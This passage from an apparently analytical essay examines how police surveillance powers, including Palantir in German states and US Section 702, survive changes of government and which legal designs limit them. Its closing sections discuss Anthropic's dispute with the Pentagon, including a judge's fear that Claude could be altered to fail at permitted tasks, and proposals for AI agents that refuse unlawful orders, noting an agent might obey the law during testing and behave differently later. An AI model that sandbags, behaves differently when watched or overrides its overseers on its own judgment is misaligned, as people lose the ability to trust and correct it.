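The interior ministry defended the software on practical grounds, telling parliament that no other product on the market met all of its requirements (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einführung der Palantir-Software in der Landesverwaltung Baden-Württemberg*, 2026). It said that building one would take years and that leaving the police without the capability for that long would be irresponsible. Gehring said he had asked companies in person and they always told him they could do it, but not now. The SPD answered that the federal domestic intelligence agency had found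 an alternative, a program from the French company ChapsVision. France's domestic intelligence service is moving to the same supplier, though its Palantir contract runs until 2028.

The police had not been using the software, which weakens the ministry's argument about urgency. In July 2026 technicians had connected it to servers in Hesse but were still integrating it with the state's own systems. At the start of December the state hoped to have it ready by the end of the year, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Warum Baden-Württemberg zunächst weiter an Palantir festhält*. By then 21 of the contract's 60 months had passed and the software had not yet helped to solve a crime. If the price is spread evenly, the state had paid nearly €9 million for those months.

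### A new supplier for the same power

North Rhine-Westphalia is replacing Palantir with Celonis, a software company from Munich. According to Grüne NRW's *Nutzung der Überwachungssoftware Palantir in NRW beenden*, the state's contract with Palantir was due to end in October 2026, and the state sought a successor through a Europe-wide tender that did not exclude Palantir. Of the four parts of this enforcement power, only the software changes, while the police law that permits the analysis, the data, and the officers trained to search it remain.

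Most of the German dispute has been about the supplier. Opponents fear that data will flow to the United States, or that an American government could put pressure on a company that German police depend on. There is little evidence so far for the first fear. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute examined the source code for Bavaria's police and found no backdoors, and Baden-Württemberg says that outside staff may maintain the servers only under police supervision. The second fear is harder to dismiss, because reviewing source code can't show how an American government will act in 2029.

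A German supplier would remove both fears, but it would leave open who gives the police their orders. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates*, argue that the problem doesn't depend on the supplier's nationality. Proprietary systems change police work from within and, by speeding it up, can remove the bureaucratic friction that acts as a check on the state. An officer who needs another department's file has to ask for it, and somebody there may want to know why. If software fetches the file, the officer doesn't have to ask anyone, and the log entry works as a check only if somebody reads it.

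Replacing Palantir may even make the power easier to keep, because it removes the objection that united Greens, Social Democrats and many of their voters. The remaining opponents, who object to the analysis itself, form a weaker coalition.

### Saxony-Anhalt after the election

The AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, an eastern state of about two million people, on 6 September 2026. It took 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, three short of a majority, and in October one of its members became the parliament's president. The state's domestic intelligence office classifies the party's branch there as right-wing extremist.

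On 8 December parliament voted on a premier. The AfD's Ulrich Siegmund received 41 votes, one fewer than he needed in the first ballot, according to ZDF's *Siegmund scheitert im ersten Wahlgang knapp*. The SPD and the Greens backed Tamara Zieschang of the CDU, who became the state's interior minister in 2021, and she received 26. Eva von Angern of the Left received ten, and six members abstained. Siegmund received two more votes than his party has seats, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can be sure who cast them. The session then paused until noon, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Keine Entscheidung im ersten Wahlgang* (2026).

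Siegmund doesn't necessarily need another vote. Volmer (2026), in *AfD-Kandidat Siegmund hat viele Trümpfe in der Hand*, noted in September that he could become premier without a majority and could use the threat of a new election to pressure the others. If earlier ballots fail and parliament doesn't dissolve itself, the state constitution provides for a final ballot in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Zieschang and von Angern had 36 votes between them, so Siegmund would have beaten even a joint candidate unless most of those who abstained had also backed that candidate.

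### What an interior minister controls

Policing in Germany is mainly a state responsibility, so a state's interior minister commands nearly all the police officers residents meet. In Saxony-Anhalt, the domestic intelligence office is a department of the interior ministry, so an AfD interior minister would also be in charge of the officials who monitor the AfD.

The minister's officers would also keep their access to systems that all the states share. INPOL is the national police database of wanted people, stolen property and fingerprints, and another network lets forces share information on particular kinds of crime, such as drug trafficking. Baden-Württemberg's ministry has confirmed that these systems work independently of Palantir, so a state doesn't need special software to take part. The ministry decides how strictly to check the search logs and what happens to an officer who looks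 up somebody without a good reason.

In July 2026, Baden-Württemberg listed three states as using Palantir's analysis software, and Saxony-Anhalt was not one of them. Starting such a system requires budget money and a statute that satisfies the 2023 judgment, and a minority government would need other parties' votes for whichever it lacked. An AfD minister in Hesse or Bavaria would not face this obstacle, because both states already have the law and the software.

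Many other decisions need no majority in parliament. Thiel and Trapp (2026), in *Eine bundesweite Gefahr*, discuss what a state executive can do without one, and they describe the interior ministry as an especially coveted post. A minister can:

- send certain top officials into early retirement without giving a reason, and choose their successors
- order the police to concentrate on particular offences or places, which also affects whose names enter the files
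- change the ministry's internal rules on matters the statutes leave open
- tell the immigration offices how strictly to apply federal law on deportation
- decide how much effort the intelligence office puts into each group it monitors

None of these lets a minister order something illegal. Courts can overturn police measures, and public prosecutors, who answer to the justice ministry, direct criminal investigations. But a minister who wants more identity checks outside mosques and fewer at far-right concerts can achieve much of that legally.

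### Should the other states hold information back?

Before the vote, officials in other states considered whether to withhold sensitive information from an AfD-run ministry. The worry is greatest for intelligence on right-wing extremists and Russia, since a careless or disloyal official could expose an informant. The domestic intelligence agencies must by law share information relevant to one another's work, unless overriding security interests prevent it. The other states could therefore withhold particular reports, but a blanket refusal would probably end up in court.

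The police databases are harder to withhold. If the other states cut off Saxony-Anhalt's access to INPOL, an officer in Magdeburg who stops a car wouldn't learn that the driver is wanted for murder in Hamburg. The state's residents, most of whom didn't vote for the AfD, would lose protection, and criminals would have a reason to travel through the state. In the model, neither side can deter the other from misusing automated tools by punishing it. The other states could do so here by cutting off access, but this would harm people who aren't responsible for the misuse.

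### What the AfD says it wants

The AfD's members in Baden-Württemberg's parliament gave the clearest statement of the party's position in July 2026, when they proposed conditions for Palantir. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, they wanted an independent security test before the software went into use and a full record of the company's access to it. They also wanted a ban on new data sources and AI functions without a law and parliament's approval, a European and preferably German replacement, and a report to parliament every six months.

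Most of that list is consistent with Green positions, and the demand for a law goes further than the cabinet decision that the Greens accepted. But the AfD gave different reasons. It wrote that digital analysis is necessary against terrorism and organised crime, and that it could also be a useful aid in carrying out "remigration", the party's word for removing large numbers of immigrants from the country. The party's critics fear that this would extend to German citizens of foreign descent.

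The party asked for those limits in opposition, and other parties have changed such demands considerably once in office. Its members in other states may also think differently. But the 2023 judgment would make it hard to use broad data analysis for deportations. An expired residence permit isn't a danger to life or to the security of the state, so a law permitting such searches would have to restrict them to small amounts of data and simple methods. Immigration offices can already look people up in the central register of foreigners without this software.

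### The case for handing the powers over

There is a serious argument that an elected AfD minister should get everything a CDU minister had. The AfD received far more votes than any other party in Saxony-Anhalt. If the other parties accept a police power for themselves but not for the AfD, they are asking voters to accept two sets of rules. Withholding the powers would also confirm what the AfD tells its supporters about the established parties, and a future group of AfD-led states could cite 2026 as a precedent for cutting off a state governed by the Left.

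The argument is strong against punishing one state but weaker as a defence of the powers themselves. A minister takes office subject to legal limits, and an election result of 43.8% is no mandate to remove them. Nor does it entitle anyone to tools that the previous government could have declined to build. Between Hesse's purchase in 2017 and the autumn of 2026, the established parties could have written laws on the assumption that the AfD might one day apply them, but they spent much of that time arguing about which company should supply the software.

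## Which institutional designs limited expansion

Some of the limits in these cases came from rules that outlast a government, and others from officials who happened to show restraint. The table shows who backed each power, what happened when office changed hands, and which rule or institution made the most difference.

| Case | Coalition behind it | Change of power | Reversed | Stayed | Design that mattered |
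|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | Presidents of both parties | Each new president | Emergencies that only one party wanted | Most sanctions emergencies | Congress lost its simple-majority vote to end one |
| Israeli phone tracking | Netanyahu's cabinet, later Blue and White | June 2021 | Contact tracing | Phone database | Quick expiry without a Knesset vote, and a court ruling |
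| Section 702 | Most Republicans, security specialists in both parties | 2009, 2017, 2021, 2025 | Some FBI searches, then the law itself | Collection until March 2027 | Sunset clause, weakened by a transition clause |
| Predictive policing in three US cities | Police chiefs, software firms | None between parties | Scores and forecasts | Crime records, control rooms | An audit, cost, and an ordinance in Santa Cruz |
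| Facial recognition in San Francisco, New Orleans and Virginia | Police, moderate Democrats, Virginia Republicans | Virginia, 2022 | Two of three bans | San Francisco's ban, conditions elsewhere | Ordinary laws that a new majority could amend |
| Live facial recognition in Britain | Conservatives, then Labour | July 2024 | Nothing | All of it, and it grew | None, since police write the rules |
| Face scans by US immigration agents | Both parties collected the photographs | January 2025 | Biden's limits | Over 1.2 billion images | A directive that officials could remove |
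| US plate readers | Local police and councils of both parties | January 2025, federally | About 280 local programmes | Most of the network | Contracts a city could end |
| Hungarian facial recognition | Fidesz and two smaller right-wing parties | May 2026 | The legal basis of the Pride ban | Searches for any petty offence | An EU court ruling |
| Polish spyware | PiS | December 2023 | Pegasus, before the election | Blanket storage of phone data | Israel's control of exports |
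| German police data analysis | CDU, CSU, Greens, SPD, depending on the state | Hesse, January 2024 | Broad searches without a specific danger | The software or a replacement | Constitutional court |

On the before-and-after test, Israel's contact tracing returned to its starting point on targets, offences, data and approval. Predictive policing in Santa Cruz did too, except that police there now need more approval than before the first pilot. In several other cases, the state can target fewer people than at the peak, or needs a better reason to target them. Virginia's local police ended up with more rules than before the ban.

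Almost no government reduced the data it held. Israel kept its phone records, Los Angeles its interview cards, Hungary its passport photographs and the US government its border photographs. Most of the new limits therefore restrict how officials may use collections that keep growing.

The designs below are ranked by how strong the evidence is that each limit survives people who want to remove it, from the strongest evidence to none. A good idea that nobody has tried therefore comes near the bottom. The evidence consists of these eleven rows, several of which include no change of party, and about a dozen episodes from elsewhere. Only the court rulings and the sunset clauses have more than a handful of episodes behind them, and one new case could reorder the middle of the list.

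### Constitutional limits that courts enforce

Court rulings limited governments of several parties. The US Supreme Court's 1957 reading of the Smith Act stopped most prosecutions under it, Israel's High Court narrowed contact tracing, and Germany's constitutional court made Hesse rewrite its law. Each ruling bound the next government, which could not undo it with an ordinary vote.

Courts vary widely in how quickly they rule. Israel's court ruled within six weeks of the first tracking order, Germany's more than four years after Hesse passed its law, and the Smith Act was 17 years old when the US Supreme Court narrowed it. Much depends on who may sue. German judges heard people who couldn't show that the police had searched for them, and the European Court of Human Rights did the same for Polish activists. In 2013, the US Supreme Court instead dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because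 the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who brought it couldn't prove that the NSA had intercepted their messages, which only the NSA knew.

Governments rarely defy a court outright. They write a new law that satisfies the judgment or turn to another statute, as Trump did within hours of the ruling against his tariffs. A party with enough time can choose the judges, as PiS did in Poland. Courts can also remove a limit, as *Chadha* did with Congress's control of emergencies.

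The German judgment could cause the police to miss a plot that nobody suspected, because it bars them from running an open-ended search of all their files unless there is a specific danger.

### Short retention and deletion

New Hampshire's three-minute rule for plate records has lasted ten years under both parties. Britain tested deletion on a much larger scale.

Until 2001, police in England and Wales had to destroy the DNA of suspects who were not convicted. Tony Blair's Labour government let them keep it, and from 2004 they could take a sample from almost anyone they arrested. In December 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom*, that keeping innocent people's DNA indefinitely violated their right to private life. Labour responded with a law that would have kept most of those profiles for six years. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats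 that took office in May 2010 never brought it into force. In 2012 the coalition passed a law with stricter limits on retention, and by late 2013 the authorities had deleted more than 1.7 million profiles.

This case comes closest to a clean reversal of a large surveillance power after a change of government. It required both a court ruling and a new coalition whose parties had criticised the database in opposition. To restore the deleted profiles, a later government would have to find the people and take new samples.

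Custody photographs of people without convictions were handled differently. In 2012 the High Court ruled that London's police could not lawfully keep them under their existing policy. But police computer systems had no easy way to identify these photographs, and since 2017 forces have generally deleted them only on request. Police now use the collection for facial recognition searches. The people who specify a database can therefore make deletion easy or impractical years before anyone disputes whether the records should be kept.

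A government can get round a deletion rule by buying the same records from a broker or searching a neighbour's archive. It can also lengthen the retention period, but it then has to wait for the archive to fill. Short retention hinders detectives when they learn of a suspect after the records have been deleted. This is a bigger problem in murder cases than in car theft, where most of the benefit comes from immediate alerts.

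### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power unless legislators renew it, so a new government that wants to drop an inherited power doesn't have to win a vote or defend a repeal bill.

There is little research on whether sunset clauses limit expansion. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a shortage of empirical studies despite a growing theoretical literature. The individual records are mixed, but most show renewal.

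In the United States, Congress set 16 parts of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing the other two, along with a related power from 2004. Their expiry date in June 2015 forced the vote that ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. All three powers lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and Trump failed to agree on renewing them, though a transition clause kept them available for investigations already under way.

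In *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, Lauenroth (2025) cites Section 702 as proof that repeated renewal forces Congress to deliberate, and contrasts it with the 2001 authorisation to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, which has no end date. Presidents of both parties have since applied the authorisation to groups that didn't exist in 2001.

British renewals of counterterrorism powers were often perfunctory. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* records that four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing the renewal, spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing indefinite detention of foreign terrorist suspects. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet, in 2006. In October 2016 the Commons renewed the powers that had replaced control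 orders without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). Parliament renews such powers through a short order that members can accept or reject but not amend.

Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) predicted in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* that an approaching expiry date would have little effect on the power of Australia's domestic intelligence agency to question and detain people. They were only partly right, because in 2020 parliament abolished the detention power, which the agency had never used. The same act let the agency question people about more subjects and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14.

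In Britain, an annual renewal requirement worked best after a change of government. In 2006 Parliament doubled the time police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge, from 14 days to 28, but the longer limit would lapse unless Parliament renewed it each year. The coalition elected in 2010 renewed it once, for six months, then let it expire. The limit returned to 14 days in January 2011, still twice the seven days allowed until 2003.

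Expiry dates seem to matter more when legislators can amend the text, as Congress can with Section 702, or when the governing coalition is divided, as in Israel. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) connects expiry with a formal review of what the law has done, which would at least give legislators something to discuss.

Sunset clauses may also make powers easier to create, because legislators who would refuse a permanent power will accept a temporary one. A majority that wants to keep the power can then add a transition clause or attach the renewal to a must-pass bill, as supporters of Section 702 hope to do this winter. Agencies, meanwhile, have to run a programme that might end because of an unrelated dispute.

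### Statutes instead of internal directives

Two sets of rules from the Biden years suggest that limits written into law may last longer than an agency's internal rules. The Department of Homeland Security's internal directive on face recognition disappeared from its website within weeks of Trump's return. Congress wrote the FBI's main rules for searching Section 702 data into law in 2024, and searches for Americans stayed far below their 2022 level in Trump's first year back. This is only one comparison, and the FBI had begun cutting its searches before Congress acted.

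A statute limits officials only as far as its wording reaches, and sometimes the public doesn't know how a court has interpreted that wording. From 2006, the surveillance court accepted that a law covering records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation covered nearly everyone's phone records, which Americans learned in 2013. Section 702 now has a similar problem. The privacy group EPIC has sued for the release of the court's March 2026 ruling, which was 72 days overdue (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

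Exceptions can also remove much of a statute's force. The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from sharing people's records without their consent, except for any "routine use" that the agency itself has announced. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act*, argues that the act needs wider coverage and an independent body to oversee it.

Statutes take longer to correct than directives. A Virginia statute stopped police from using facial recognition, even to identify bodies, and they had to wait a year for the legislature to fix it.

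### Prior approval by a judge

Requiring a judge to approve each target limits how many people a government can watch. Section 702 doesn't require this approval and covers several hundred times as many targets as the older rules that do, though part of the gap exists because Section 702 is for foreigners abroad.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of the surveillance court's influence. From 1979 to 2012 the court turned down about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications, but in 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators that over three months its questions had led to substantive changes in about a quarter of the cases. Neither figure includes the applications that agents never wrote because they knew a judge would read them, and this deterrence may be the court's largest effect.

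Judicial approval is weakened because a judge usually hears only one side. Polish judges approved the use of Pegasus spyware without knowing what it was, and American judges let the FBI surveil Carter Page based on faulty applications. A government can also avoid the judge by buying the data or by persuading the legislature to replace individual approval with a yearly certificate.

The main drawback for the police is lost time, although American law lets the attorney general start urgent surveillance and apply to the court within seven days.

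### Contracts that a city can end

Plate readers account for far more reversals than any other tool in the table. But nearly all the cancelled contracts were with one company, and few were cancelled long enough ago for a new council that wants the cameras back to have taken office.

Exit terms determined whether a government could stop using a system. Tempe could switch off its cameras, but the Greens, who led the government of Baden-Württemberg, could not leave a five-year contract that most of their voting members wanted to end. An early termination clause adds a little to the initial price and is most valuable to whichever party joins the government later.

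A city's decision to cancel surveillance technology doesn't bind anyone else. A police charity can pay for the equipment, as in San Francisco, or a private group can own it, as in New Orleans. POGO's *Is the Surveillance Reckoning Finally Here?* (2026) concludes that Congress has to act. A city that cancels also loses investigative leads, as Austin's mayor acknowledged.

### Council approval of new surveillance tools

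Since 2016, about two dozen American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require departments to publish a policy for a surveillance tool and get the council's approval before using it. The ACLU promotes a model version called Community Control Over Police Surveillance.

Councils have mostly approved what the police asked for. San Diego passed an ordinance in 2022 and set up a privacy board of residents. In 2023 the board advised against a network of streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved it. In early 2024 the council exempted many tools from review after departments complained that hundreds were backlogged. Seattle's council approved police cameras and a real-time crime centre in 2024 against the advice of its surveillance working group.

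New York's 2020 law only requires the police to publish their policies. In 2022, the police department's inspector general found that the department had largely complied, but that its policies were so general that residents could learn little from them.

This evidence comes from individual cities, with no comparison between similar places that did and didn't have an ordinance. An ordinance creates a written rule that reporters and courts can compare with what officers do, though it can't make a council refuse equipment. Such a comparison turned the live alerts in New Orleans into a scandal. A new majority can weaken an ordinance by ordinary vote, and in San Francisco the mayor bypassed the board by going to the voters. Departments also spend staff time on paperwork for equipment that nobody objects to, which is how San Diego's backlog arose.

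### Independent oversight bodies

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats, at most three of which can go to one party, and its members can read classified files. In January 2014 a majority concluded that the NSA's phone records programme had no proper legal basis and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the next year. In September 2023 another majority, all Democrats, recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval before the FBI could search the Section 702 database for information about Americans, and the two Republicans dissented.

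Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in January 2025, leaving one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and no quorum to begin new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. On 2 April 2026, with Section 702 about to expire, the board's staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The report largely praised the programme, and civil liberties groups questioned its independence, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A supporter writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) thought the report made a strong case for renewal and confirmed the value of searches for information about Americans.

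The staff may well be right about that value, but in 2026 nobody was left to disagree, so members of Congress could not compare the majority's view with a dissent as they could in 2023.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled their removal unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling during the appeal. The case then waited for *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably applies to other commissions that enforce laws against private parties. It may not apply to the privacy board, which only reviews and advises the government. The board's members still have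 to show that Congress meant to protect them from dismissal. James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) urged the appeals court in November to side with them.

The quorum rule makes the board easier to disable. A regulatory commission without a quorum cannot issue regulations, but when a watchdog lacks one, its oversight stops while the activity it oversees continues. Congress could change this by barring new surveillance certifications while the board lacks a quorum. Nobody has tried this, and it would have drawbacks: a president could fill the seats with loyalists, and a Senate that disliked the programme could end it by confirming no one. Oversight requires little from the agencies beyond staff time, which probably helps explain why legislatures like to offer it.

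### Suppliers that refuse

Some companies that sell AI to governments limit how their customers may use it. Anthropic's contracts with the US Defense Department prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before his deadline. Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

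The term "lawful" is broad here. Government lawyers think it includes searches of location records bought from data brokers, and an AI model could look for patterns in those records on a scale that human analysts could not.

Anthropic sued in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared the company might alter Claude so that it failed at tasks the contract allowed,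 as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority considered the company's good intentions irrelevant.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

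Thayer (2026) makes a serious opposing argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objecting to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can't remove a company's directors, and a firm whose limits reassure people this year may have new owners in five years.

When a company refuses to supply a government, the government's simplest response is to find another supplier, as the Pentagon soon did with OpenAI. Similarly, after IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police in June 2020, Clearview AI and others kept selling it. Refusal worked best in Poland, where Israel controlled the export of a product with few substitutes. A successful refusal also stops uses that nobody objected to, because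 the whole contract ends.

### Rising majorities for renewal

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes making emergency powers harder to renew as the shock of an attack fades, because sunset clauses tend to be renewed routinely. The president could act alone for a week or two after an attack while Congress met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%, so a minority of just over a fifth could eventually end the emergency.

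Section 702 is not an emergency law, but its renewal votes show how strict the rule is. If renewals had needed 60%, then 70%, then 80%, the House's 72% in 2012 would have been enough, but its 61% in 2018 would have ended the programme. Members would presumably have bargained differently, and might have added a warrant requirement to win the missing votes.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) object to a separate regime for emergencies and distrust talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. Ackerman's scheme would have let the government detain people for up to 45 days on weaker evidence than usual. In reply, Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, defended a temporary regime as a way to prevent permanent and widespread losses of rights after repeated attacks. In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Adrian Vermeule (2011) makes the more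 practical objection that if Congress is as easily frightened as Ackerman thinks, it is unlikely to pass such a law or to respect it in a crisis. An ordinary statute wouldn't bind a later Congress anyway, since a simple majority could amend it.

South Africa's 1996 constitution has a milder version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, parliament can extend it once by a simple majority, and each further extension needs 60%. During Covid, the government instead declared a state of disaster under a 2002 law, which a minister could extend month by month without a vote, and kept it in place for two years. That is the only test of the idea here, and the government avoided the rule. Where such a rule did apply, the police could lose a power they still needed because a fifth of legislators wanted something in return for their votes.

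### Software that refuses unlawful orders

Governments may soon use AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, for work that officials do now. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers build these agents to obey the law even when the person instructing them wants otherwise. The law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it the rights of a person. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it official power. The aim is to restore the kind of check that IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters provided under Nixon.

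*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether law-following AI is legally and technically feasible. There is legal precedent, since some legal systems already impose duties on bodies that aren't legal persons. The technical part is harder, because an agent might obey the law during testing and behave differently later.

No government has yet kept a law-following AI agent through a change of power, but older cases suggest what one could catch. It should have refused to audit people for supporting McGovern. It would probably have identified the Pride marchers in Hungary, because parliament had made attendance an offence and allowed the search. In Poland, it would have found a court order for each Pegasus target. A majority could still get its orders carried out by changing the law or finding a lawyer to reinterpret it.

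A government can also insist on software that doesn't refuse orders. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses doesn't formally conflict with software that refuses only unlawful ones, but somebody has to decide which uses are lawful, and the department doesn't want the supplier to do it. An agent that misreads a vague statute might also block the search for a kidnapped child, so any police force would want an override. If the minister controls the override, the minister also decides which orders the software can refuse.
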